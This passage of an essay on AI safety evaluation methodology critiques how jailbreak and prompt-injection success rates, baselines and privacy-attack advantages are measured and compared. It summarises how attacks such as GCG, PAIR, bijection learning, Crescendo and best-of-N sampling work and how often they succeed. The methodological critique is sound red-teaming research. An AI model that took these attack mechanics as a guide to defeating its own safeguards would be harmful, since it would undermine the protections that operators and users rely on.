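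Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, draw the opposite conclusion from their ten-person pilot. They would replace formal hypothesis tests with detailed descriptions of how people use the system, because they say regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Close observation may well reveal how one gifted participant succeeded, but some developers need a yes-or-no answer before a release. Amazon used its trial this way. After the radiological result, it added safety training, updated its filters and tested the model again.

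In the network trial, the mean score was 65.95 with the agent and 26.75 without it. But the highest score, 158, came from someone working without a language model, and the highest score with one was 135. Of the 20 people who had the agent, 7 found nothing on the internal network. An evaluator worried about rare, capable attackers would learn more from these individual results than from the difference between the means.

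## The case for fixing what is counted before correcting it

Subtracting a baseline is only useful if the attack success rate (ASR) measures the right thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published ASRs don't measure the right thing for showing that one attack is stronger than another or one system safer. Two ASRs can differ just because the testers counted different things, and subtracting a baseline doesn't generally fix that.

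Chouldechova and colleagues compare red teaming to a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years, while 40% of patients on the standard treatment survive for three. The new drug may be no better, however many patients took part. Medical researchers would reject that comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues found the same kind of comparison in widely cited work on jailbreaks.

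### What a success rate is meant to estimate

Testers calculate an ASR from one list of requests, responses and verdicts, but they usually want to draw a conclusion about cases they didn't test. To define the quantity they are after, the estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues use a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion says, for any request and response, whether the response really is a failure of the kind under study. It is an ideal, such as the verdict of experts applying the developer's policy. The judge in the actual test stands in for it.
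- The goal distribution describes which harmful requests matter and how common each one is. The test prompts ought to be a sample from it.
- The conditions cover what the attacker has and may do, including its access to the model and whether it can tune the attack on the system under test.

Given these three parts and a rule for combining repeated attempts, the quantity to estimate is the probability that the attacker achieves a goal drawn at random from the distribution.

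A comparison of two ASRs then has to meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A comparison of two-year survival with three-year survival fails this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately estimates its own probability. A test fails this condition if its prompts aren't harmful, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one system's responses than on the other's.

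A precise definition of an unsafe response is not enough. Testers could define it as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and count those responses perfectly, but the count would have nothing to do with safety.

The name "attack success rate" is misleading because in jailbreak research it usually means the share of goals achieved, not the share of attack attempts that succeed. An attacker with one goal who fails 99 times and then succeeds has a rate of 100% by goals and 1% by attempts. Gray Swan's contests count by attempts. Dziemian (2026) reports on one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with rates based on all the attempts.

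### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper that introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The paper compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to the request so that the model complies. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an older model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. The paper concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

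The researchers counted different things for the two attacks. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search, added the final string to the request and generated a single response.

It is easy to work out how much the extra attempts could matter. If one response succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

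1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 would therefore look far better than GCG. If all requests were equally hard, a p of less than 0.006 would be enough for Generation Exploitation to reach 0.89.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't help here, because the baseline is the same for both attacks. Random guessing would score about zero, and subtracting the success rate of a single plain request still leaves the lead at 58 percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500-step search worked. Readers usually can't make this correction themselves, because it requires detailed records of individual attempts.

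### Some requests succeed far more often than others

Generation Exploitation might have scored well because of its settings or because of its many attempts. To find out which, Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, about 20% of single responses succeeded under nearly every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response success rate also rose with randomness.

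A simplified example shows how the success rate for single tries can stay flat while the rate after 49 tries climbs. Suppose that with little randomness, two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is then 20% after either one try or 49. Now suppose that with more randomness, each of the ten requests has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try. The single-try rate is still 20%, but after 49 tries all ten requests will almost certainly have succeeded at least once. The real change was less extreme. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but fewer had almost no chance of succeeding.

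For the same reason, putting an average success rate into the formula can give a badly wrong prediction. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured rates for prompt injection against two recent models.

| Test | Attempts | Measured | Formula, using the one-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
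| | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The formula's estimate is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred or more, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and attacks on others almost never succeed. *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, attributes to Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) the general explanation that when many requests have a success probability close to zero, the average success rate approaches 100% much more slowly than the rate for any single request.

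Testers can also use this variation to save effort. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat each request's success probability as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the distribution to a few attempts per request and use it to predict the success rate over many more.

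The conditions of a test can matter more than the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 without safeguards resisted all 200 attempts. In the graphical interface, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Giving the plain request as many tries

If a jailbreak gets 50 attempts at each request, the natural baseline is the unaltered request with 50 attempts. A large 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried the baseline with equal attempts on the prompts from that study.

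They sent its 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the model's choice of words very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% (±4 points) on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

| Baseline for the best jailbreak (P = 0.88) | G | P − G | (P − G)/(1 − G) |
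|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one attempt | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Plain request, 50 attempts | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The five-point difference is only a rough guide because the two studies used different judges, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges would mostly agree. The high temperature is also a reason for caution, because an attacker who can't change the temperature can't use this baseline, and very random text may be incoherent in ways that fool a judge. A better test would use the same judge and settings for both, as Nguyen and colleagues also recommend.

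Even when the jailbreak and the plain request get the same number of attempts, the measured advantage depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 5% of attempts and the plain request on 1%, and every request is equally hard.

| Attempts each | Jailbreak, P | Plain request, G | P − G | (P − G)/(1 − G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0 points | 0.04 |
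| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 30.6 points | 0.34 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 39.5% | 52.8 points | 0.87 |
| 392 | 100.0% | 98.1% | 1.9 points | 1.00 |

In every row, the jailbreak is five times as likely as the plain request to succeed on any one attempt. As the number of attempts increases, the difference between their success rates grows to more than 50 points and then almost disappears, while the normalised advantage climbs to 1. A tester could make the same jailbreak look powerful or nearly useless by choosing the number of attempts, so it is safer to publish the whole curve than a single point.

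Attacks allowed the same number of attempts can also differ in the effort they require. GCG needs access to the model's internal workings and hundreds of steps of computation before it produces its final string, whereas anyone can send a request 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues also propose a tougher baseline, the Best-of-N jailbreak, which randomly changes the prompt on each try. There is little reason to use a sophisticated new attack that can't beat this baseline.

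### Test prompts that aren't harmful

The 2024 comparison also had a second problem, with measurement validity. Its 160 prompts cover 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies forbid. When the researchers sent each prompt once without a jailbreak, the success rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, it reached 80–94%.

Many of the prompts were innocent, so those rates are weak evidence that the models were very unsafe. One prompt was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" A helpful answer wouldn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

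Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many of the prompts ask whether the model can do something, such as help build an AI system for lobbying, without giving the details it would need to do it. The one clear violation was a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused to answer. The 2024 comparison had nevertheless presented an ASR above 0.80 in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's ban on political uses.

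Subtraction can in fact help with harmless prompts. Suppose a share h of the prompts is harmless, and that the system always answers them and the judge always counts the answer as a success. Let P* and G* be the rates on the prompts that really are harmful. Then

P = h + (1 − h)P* and G = h + (1 − h)G*,

and therefore

(P − G)/(1 − G) = (P* − G*)/(1 − G*).

The harmless prompts do not affect the normalised advantage. Suppose they make up 30% of the test and always count as successes, and the success rate on the rest is 40% with a jailbreak and 10% without. The harmless prompts inflate the raw rate under attack to 58%, but the normalised advantage is 0.33, the same as it would be without them.

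Subtraction works only if the jailbreak has no effect on the harmless prompts, but encoding a prompt may well confuse the system into giving no useful answer. Subtraction also cannot make up for a lack of prompts that ask for something clearly forbidden. If only one political prompt in ten does so, the corrected result for that category depends almost entirely on that prompt and on how the judge treats the borderline ones.

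Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness. Prompts about adult content might be much easier to get answered than prompts about hate simply because of how the prompts were written. A difference would be meaningful if the prompts in both categories were samples of what users really ask.

### One attack with many settings

An attack often has many variants, and researchers tend to publish the success rate for only a few of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much this leaves out. They ran two attacks under a range of settings, using 100 harmful prompts and small open models.

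One attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal. It was tried with three sets of instructions for the rewriting model and one to three rounds. The other attack, bijection learning, uses examples to teach the target a letter-substitution code, then sends the request in that code. Its settings were the number of letters left unchanged and the number of examples.

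| Attack and target | Settings tried | Best setting | Mean of settings | Prompts broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |

They propose that researchers publish two more numbers alongside the best rate. The first is union coverage, shown in the last column of the table. The second is variant sensitivity, defined as (best − mean)/best, which is 0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral-7B and 0.43 for PAIR on the same model.

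One objection is that only the best rate matters, since a sensible attacker will use the best setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal reply that an attacker can also switch settings and break prompts that the best one misses. That is a good argument for union coverage but not for the mean, which describes an attacker who picks settings at random. A researcher could also lower the mean just by including more settings that never work.

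Union coverage also counts more attempts than the best rate does. With three rounds of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of prompts. If those successes were independent, at least one set would have succeeded on about 93% of prompts, but the actual figure was 88%. The extra coverage may therefore come from trying three times. Running the best instructions three times would show whether using different instructions adds any coverage beyond that.

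The best bijection result needs a plain-request baseline even more. The 81% on Mistral-7B came from the setting that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not in code. The 30 settings that changed some letters averaged 6%, and none exceeded 28%. Mistral-7B complied with 46% of direct requests in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, so ordinary compliance may account for much of the 81%.

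### Counting only consistent successes

A tester can also make success harder. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counts a jailbreak only if the judge finds it harmful on all K checks. If each check independently finds it harmful with probability q, the jailbreak passes with probability q^K. For q = 0.9, that is 90% with one check and 35% with ten.

In tests of four attacks on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's randomness turned off, ten checks gave the same rate as one, so that randomness caused the whole decline. Turning it up lowered the ten-check rate for Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several messages, from 86% to 32%.

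Monteuuis and colleagues present the stricter count as a test of whether a jailbreak works consistently, but their results suggest that it mostly measures how consistent the judge is. The at-least-once rate is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one success. An attacker who risks losing an account after a failed attempt would care more about reliability, and measuring that requires new responses from the model as well as new verdicts from the judge.

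The ranking of the attacks stayed the same whether the researchers required one verdict or ten. The ranking is therefore somewhat reliable for finding the strongest attack, as long as every attack is judged by the same rule. Part of the study used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict could move a rate by ten percentage points.

### Comparing current systems

Developers now publish more detail, but their figures are still hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives prompt-injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and for 1 and 200 attempts in other tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published the same spring, gives a single score against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Without results for repeated attempts on GPT-5.5, nobody can convert one company's figures into the other's.

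Even for the same model and number of attempts, published success rates can differ. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a Gray Swan test in which the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card gives 4.8% for Opus 5, also after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, though the attacks or the model's settings may have differed. A reader who compared this 4.8% with the 5.5% for Opus 4.8 would conclude that Opus 5 was barely an improvement, although the rate fell by nearly two-thirds when both models took the same test.

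## Whether subtracting a baseline makes different tests comparable

Even when testers agree on what to count, a gain of 0.01 does not necessarily mean the same thing in tests with very different baselines. This is a problem because much of the appeal of advantage is that subtracting the baseline seems to put all tests on one scale. Suppose one attack raises the rate at which a chatbot produces a working recipe from 0.1% to 1.1%, and another raises the rate at which an attacker correctly guesses a yes-or-no secret from 50% to 51%. Both have a P − G of 0.01.

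Other corrections tell these attacks apart. One is the ratio P/G. Another uses the odds of success, P/(1 − P), and takes the change in their natural logarithm:

change in log odds = ln[P/(1 − P)] − ln[G/(1 − G)].

| Correction | Recipe attack, 0.1% to 1.1% | Yes-or-no attack, 50% to 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, P − G | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Normalised advantage, (P − G)/(1 − G) | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Ratio, P/G | 11 | 1.02 |
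| Change in log odds | 2.4 | 0.04 |

The two attacks are equally strong when measured by the difference from the baseline. The yes-or-no attack is twice as strong when measured by the normalised advantage, but the recipe attack is about sixty times as strong when measured by the change in log odds.

The difference is the right measure of extra harm, since each attack adds 1,000 successes over 100,000 attempts. The ratio is better for judging how much of the success is due to the attack. The recipe attack accounts for ten of every eleven recipes, while the yes-or-no attack accounts for only one of every 51 correct guesses.

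But the ratio depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. The recipe attack cuts the failure rate from 99.9% to 98.9%, a ratio of 0.99. The yes-or-no attack cuts it from 50% to 49%, a ratio of 0.98, so it has the larger effect when the tester counts failures. Log odds avoid this problem because swapping success and failure changes only their sign.

Log odds also work poorly when a baseline is zero. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports that Llama-3.1-8B complied with none of 50 direct requests and 30 of 50 disguised ones, which makes the change in log odds infinite. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each set of results, which gives a change of 5.0. If Llama had complied with one direct request, the change would have been 3.9 with the same correction. That one response would lower the result by about 1.1,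 as much as the disguise's entire effect on Mistral-7B.

### The same leak on two scales

*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) uses both a difference and a change in log odds. It studies attackers who try to infer a hidden yes-or-no label, such as whether someone who clicked on an advert then bought something, when the other details of the click are visible. Randomised response protects the labels by flipping each one with a fixed probability before release. Aggregation instead sorts the records into random groups and releases only the share of "yes" labels in each group.

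The additive advantage is the success rate of the best attacker who sees the release, minus that of the best attacker who sees only the other details. The multiplicative advantage, which applies to one record and one release, is the log odds of "yes" after the attacker sees the release, minus the log odds before.

Suppose 3% of people buy, and the data are released only as the share of buyers in each group of eight. About 78% of the groups will contain no buyers, and a released share of zero reveals every label in the group. Without the released shares, the attacker would guess "no" for everyone and be right 97% of the time. The additive advantage is less than one in a million, even though the log odds of "yes" fall to minus infinity for each person in the groups with no buyers.

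How much this matters depends on the secret. Confirming that someone didn't buy a product is usually harmless, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure reflects which label is more sensitive. They recommend the additive measure as a rough guide to the average person's risk, and the multiplicative one for catching rare but severe disclosures.

The choice of scale affected their results. Measured by additive advantage, randomised response and aggregation offered similar trade-offs between privacy and the accuracy of models trained on the released labels. Randomised response offered a better trade-off when measured by multiplicative advantage, especially on advertising data where "yes" labels were rare. With privacy parameter ε, randomised response can never change the log odds by more than ε, whereas aggregation sometimes reveals a label completely.

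The additive figure also depends heavily on how predictable the labels already were. At ε = 1, randomised response flips 27% of labels. If a label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the attacker's advantage is 0.23. On one dataset in the experiments, the advantage was only 0.00095, because a noisy label changes the attacker's best guess only if the attacker previously put the chance of "yes" between 27% and 73%. The same protection therefore gave advantages that differed by a factor of more than 200.

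### When the target is rare

The prior is the probability, before any attack, that a case is positive. It is one half in the membership game of Yeom and colleagues. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) object in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* that real attackers usually face many more non-members than members. During an epidemic, for example, the members might be the patients in one hospital and the non-members everyone else in the city.

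Jayaraman and colleagues calculate what an attacker could achieve against a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 5, a weak guarantee. With an FPR of 1%, the TPR could be as high as 99%, for an advantage of 0.98. But in a group of 100 members and 10,000 non-members, the attacker would make about 99 correct identifications and raise 100 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its "member" answers that are right, would be only about 50%. They conclude that advantage "grossly overestimates the privacy threat" in such cases, and propose reporting precision alongside it.

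That conclusion seems too strong. Before the attack, each person had a 1% chance of being a patient, and anyone the attacker flags now has a 50% chance. By Bayes' rule, a "member" answer multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is about 99 here and doesn't depend on the prior. The attack provides strong evidence, but doubt remains because so few people are members.

Precision still adds useful information, because attacks with high advantage can differ greatly in how much precision they lose when members are rare. On a dataset of shopping records, a simple attack that flags records with low loss (a measure of the model's error) reached an advantage of 0.62 and a precision of 73% with equal numbers of members and non-members. With the same error rates and ten non-members per member, its precision would be about 21%. Morgan, an attack that Jayaraman and colleagues designed to flag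 only the clearest cases, had a precision of 98% with equal numbers and 97.5% at ten to one.

No single choice of prior makes differences comparable. Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, subtract the prior, π, from the attacker's precision. They prove that under differential privacy the precision cannot exceed

1 / (1 + e^(−ε)(1 − π)/π).

Thudi and colleagues found that the prior with the largest possible gain changes with ε. Setting the derivative of their bound to zero gives a prior of 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). The table shows the largest possible gain in precision over the prior, without the factor of two that they include.

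| ε | Prior with the largest gain | Gain at that prior | Gain at a prior of 0.5 | Gain at a prior of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The system with ε = 5 appears to leak about twice as much as the one with ε = 1 at a prior of 0.5, but 35 times as much at a prior of 0.01. Within each row, the change in log odds is always ε, so the gains differ only because the priors differ.

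This is compatible with the result in *SoK* that a fifty-fifty test gives the worst case for yes-or-no secrets, because that result is about the accuracy of all the attacker's answers, while Thudi and colleagues consider only the "member" answers.

### Attacks that are certain about a few people

An attack with a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0 has the same advantage, 0.01, as one with a TPR of 50.5% and an FPR of 49.5%. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the first attack flags ten people, all of them certain to be members. The second flags 1,000 people, of whom 505 are members, so it identifies no one with certainty.

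Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue on these grounds that average accuracy is the wrong measure of a privacy attack and recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR. Most attacks give each record a confidence score, so the tester can raise the threshold until only 0.1% of non-members score above it, then measure the share of members above it, which would also be 0.1% under random guessing.

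The table shows three of the attacks compared on a model that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. The advantage is calculated as 2P − 1, where P is the accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Attack | Accuracy | Advantage | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag records with low loss | 59.4% | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Flag only unusual records | 53.5% | 0.07 | 2.2% |
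| LiRA | 63.8% | 0.28 | 8.4% |

The low-loss attack has nearly three times the advantage of the attack on unusual records, yet it finds practically no members at the strict threshold. Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, and found that it was right only 48% of the time. For the 1% with the highest loss, which it labels as non-members, it was right every time. Much of its advantage therefore came from identifying non-members.

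LiRA, their own attack, does better because it judges each record separately. Some records are easy for any model, so low loss on them is weak evidence of membership. For each record, the attacker trains many models with it and many without it, then checks which group the target model's confidence on that record resembles more.

Measuring such a low FPR takes a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% meant 25 false alarms. A test with 200 non-members can't measure a rate of 0.1%. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, so Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of TPR against FPR on a logarithmic scale.

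The argument applies less directly to jailbreaks. An attacker guessing whether someone was in a dataset usually can't check the answer, so it matters whether the attacker can be certain of some guesses. An attacker who asks for forbidden instructions can see whether the system complied, though not always whether the instructions work.

### Why cryptographers square some advantages

Cryptographers themselves don't treat an advantage of 0.01 in a guessing game as equal to 0.01 in a search game. They usually express security in bits, where n bits means that breaking the scheme costs about as much as trying 2ⁿ keys. The conventional formula is

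bit security = log₂(T/ε),

where T is the attacker's running time and ε its advantage, for whichever attacker makes the result smallest. This makes sense for a search game in which the attacker can check its answers. An attack that finds the key one time in a thousand will probably find it within a few thousand tries. In a yes-or-no game the attacker can't tell which guesses were right, so it has to pool many weak guesses, and the number it needs grows like 1/ε².

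Using the same formula for both kinds of game leads to odd results. Lee gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. For a seed of λ bits, very fast tests can distinguish the output from true randomness with an advantage of about 2^(−λ/2). The conventional formula therefore gives a generator with a 128-bit seed not much more than 64 bits of security at best, although cryptographers would expect an ideal one to offer 128.

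Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, credit Micciancio and Walter with the first satisfactory definition for guessing games, in 2018. It allows the attacker to answer "don't know". Let α be the probability that the attacker gives an answer, and β the probability that an answer is right. The advantage is then

- αβ in a search game, and
- α(2β − 1)² in a yes-or-no game.

Bit security is log₂(running time / advantage). An attacker with a running time of 2⁴⁰ that finds a key with probability 2⁻²⁰ limits the scheme to 60 bits. If the attacker instead always answers a yes-or-no question, and is correct with probability β, its advantage is (2β − 1)². When 2β − 1 is 2⁻²⁰, the advantage is 2⁻⁴⁰ and the limit is 80 bits.

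Micciancio and Walter reason from information theory, starting with the share of the uncertainty about the secret that a successful attack removes. For a long secret, that share is close to the probability of finding the secret. For a single bit, guesses that are correct with probability β only slightly above one half remove very little uncertainty, and the amount shrinks with the square of 2β − 1.

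Their definition also distinguishes between the two membership attacks with an advantage of 0.01. On an even mix of members and non-members, the selective attack can output "member" in 0.5% of cases, always correctly, and "don't know" in the rest. Its advantage under their definition is 0.005. The indiscriminate attack never outputs "don't know" and is right 50.5% of the time, so its advantage is 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the selective attack's.

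Later definitions keep the square but justify it differently. In 2021, Watanabe and Yasunaga proposed measuring the total computation needed to run an attacker enough times to win with high probability. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu prove that for yes-or-no games this measure is equivalent to the 2018 definition. Lee objects that the 2018 definition relies on a hypothetical variable with no intuitive meaning, and that it always gives search problems a finite number of bits, even when attackers with unlimited computing power can learn nothing.

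Lee's alternative uses the number of games an observer needs to tell the attacker from a dummy, which is roughly proportional to 1/H². Here H is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

H² = 1 − √(PG) − √((1 − P)(1 − G)).

H² is about half the advantage when G is close to zero, and about half the square of the advantage when G is one half. The formula gives 0.0027 for the invented recipe attack and 0.00005 for the invented yes-or-no attack, so the first value is 54 times as large as the second.

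This measure works for any baseline, including those of tests with four or five options. But it uses only wins and losses, so it gives the selective and indiscriminate attacks the same score if both must always answer. It also measures how easy a gain is to demonstrate rather than how much harm the gain does.

### The kappa paradox

Statisticians have a similar difficulty with Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters. If A is the share of items on which the raters agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

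κ = (A − E)/(1 − E).

Cohen's κ has the same form as normalised advantage. It equals (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed agreement between two raters and E is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters label responses as safe or unsafe, and each is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 90.5% of responses, however many are unsafe. If half are unsafe, E is 0.5 and κ is 0.81. If 2% are unsafe, E rises to 0.873 and κ falls to 0.25, although the raters are just as accurate.

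The low κ is correct, because when almost everything is safe, two people who nearly always say "safe" will agree most of the time without reading anything. But κ depends on the sample as well as the raters, so a κ of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.25 on another doesn't show which raters are better. An attacker's gain over the best blind guess depends on the sample in the same way.

### Ceilings and sampling error

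A high baseline also leaves less room for a gain, and dividing by 1 − G to correct for that magnifies the sampling error. Suppose a tester sends 200 plain requests and 200 with the attack applied. If the success rate rises from 0% to 5%, the normalised advantage is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.015. If it rises from 90% to 95%, the normalised advantage is 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.19.

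Plain differences are noisier than raw rates too, because a measured baseline has an error of its own. With n attacked requests and m plain ones, all independent,

SE(P − G) = √[P(1 − P)/n + G(1 − G)/m].

After 1,000 trials with the attack and 1,000 without, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for the recipe attack and 2.2 for the yes-or-no attack. A one-point gain is therefore about three standard errors for the recipe attack and less than half of one for the yes-or-no attack. For the yes-or-no gain to reach two standard errors, the tester would need about 20,000 trials of each kind. If the tester knows that G is one half because a coin flip chose the secret, the second term disappears and 10,000 trials with the attack are enough.

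Sending the same requests with and without the attack usually reduces the error, because a request that is easy in one condition tends to be easy in the other. If b of the n responses change from safe to unsafe and c change from unsafe to safe, then

SE(P − G) = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

Suppose 40 of 200 plain requests get an unsafe response, and adding the attack to the same requests turns 20 safe responses unsafe and 4 unsafe responses safe. The unsafe rate rises by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4 points. If the plain and attacked requests were two separate sets of 200 with the same rates, the standard error would be 4.3 points.

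Comparing the gaps of two systems involves four measured rates. With separate samples of 200 and rates like these, the standard error of the difference between the gaps is about 6 points, compared with 4.5 for the difference between the raw rates under attack. A tester who only wants to know which system is less often unsafe under attack therefore loses precision by subtracting the baseline.

### A common zero without a common unit

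Subtracting the baseline gives different tests a common zero. If an attack adds nothing, P − G is zero on average whether the baseline is 0.1% or 90%, while the raw rate varies with the baseline. The tests also share a common unit only if an attack of fixed strength produces the same P − G at every baseline, which depends on how the attack works.

| Baseline G | P if the attack breaks a tenth of refusals | P − G (points) | P if the attack triples the odds | P − G (points) |
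|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 9.9 | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 90% | 91.0% | 1.0 | 96.4% | 6.4 |

The normalised advantage is 0.10 in every row for an attack that breaks a tenth of refusals, and the change in log odds is 1.1 in every row for an attack that triples the odds of an unsafe response. The plain difference varies with the baseline for both attacks. A tester could look for the right scale by running one attack on requests whose baselines vary widely, but there may be no such scale. Across the MLCommons hazards, the jailbreaks multiplied the odds of an unsafe response by 0.8 to 12.6.

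Some comparisons give the same result on all four scales. If two tests have the same baseline, every correction ranks the attacks in the same order as the raw success rates. If the baselines differ, the ranking is still the same on every scale whenever one attack has both the higher success rate and the lower baseline. The recipe attack has a lower baseline than the yes-or-no attack but also a lower success rate, so which is stronger depends on whether the tester is counting extra successes or weighing evidence.

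## What guessing scores on multiple-choice safety tests

Safety researchers often use multiple-choice tests to find out what a model knows about biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a program can mark the answers and nobody has to do anything dangerous. The number of options seems to determine the baseline to subtract from the model's score, since random guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time, whatever the subject.

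### Marks off for wrong answers

Let a be the share of questions that the test-taker gets right, and k the number of options. With 1/k as the baseline, the normalised advantage is

(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Examiners get the same result by taking off marks. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs 1/(k − 1), so the average score per question is

a − (1 − a)/(k − 1) = (ka − 1)/(k − 1) = (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

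With four options, a guesser makes about three mistakes for every right answer and loses a third of a point for each mistake, so the score averages about zero. The rule still rewards partial knowledge, because a student who can rule out two options and guesses between the others averages a third of a point per question.

*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) credits the correction to a 1993 article by Budescu and Bar-Hillel. The paper uses it in a test of economic reasoning where some topics have more options per question than others, so a guesser's raw accuracy would depend on the topic. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models understand film and other arts, applies the correction to each question separately. Its single-answer questions have four to eight options, so a wrong answer loses a third of a point when there are four options and a seventh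 when there are eight. Random guessing scored 0.02% on this scale.

Exams with this rule usually let people leave a question blank without losing points. The formula treats anything other than the right answer as a mistake, so a model that refuses or replies in the wrong format can score below zero without having avoided any right answers. Raman and colleagues deal with this by taking whichever valid option letter the model gives the highest probability. They report separately how often the model would have written something else.

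### Asking the same question twice

Testers can also reduce credit for lucky guesses by asking each question again with the options in a different order. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* for public leaderboards, which were ranking models by raw accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly both in the original order and after a shuffle. Random guessing then scores about 6% (25% × 25%).

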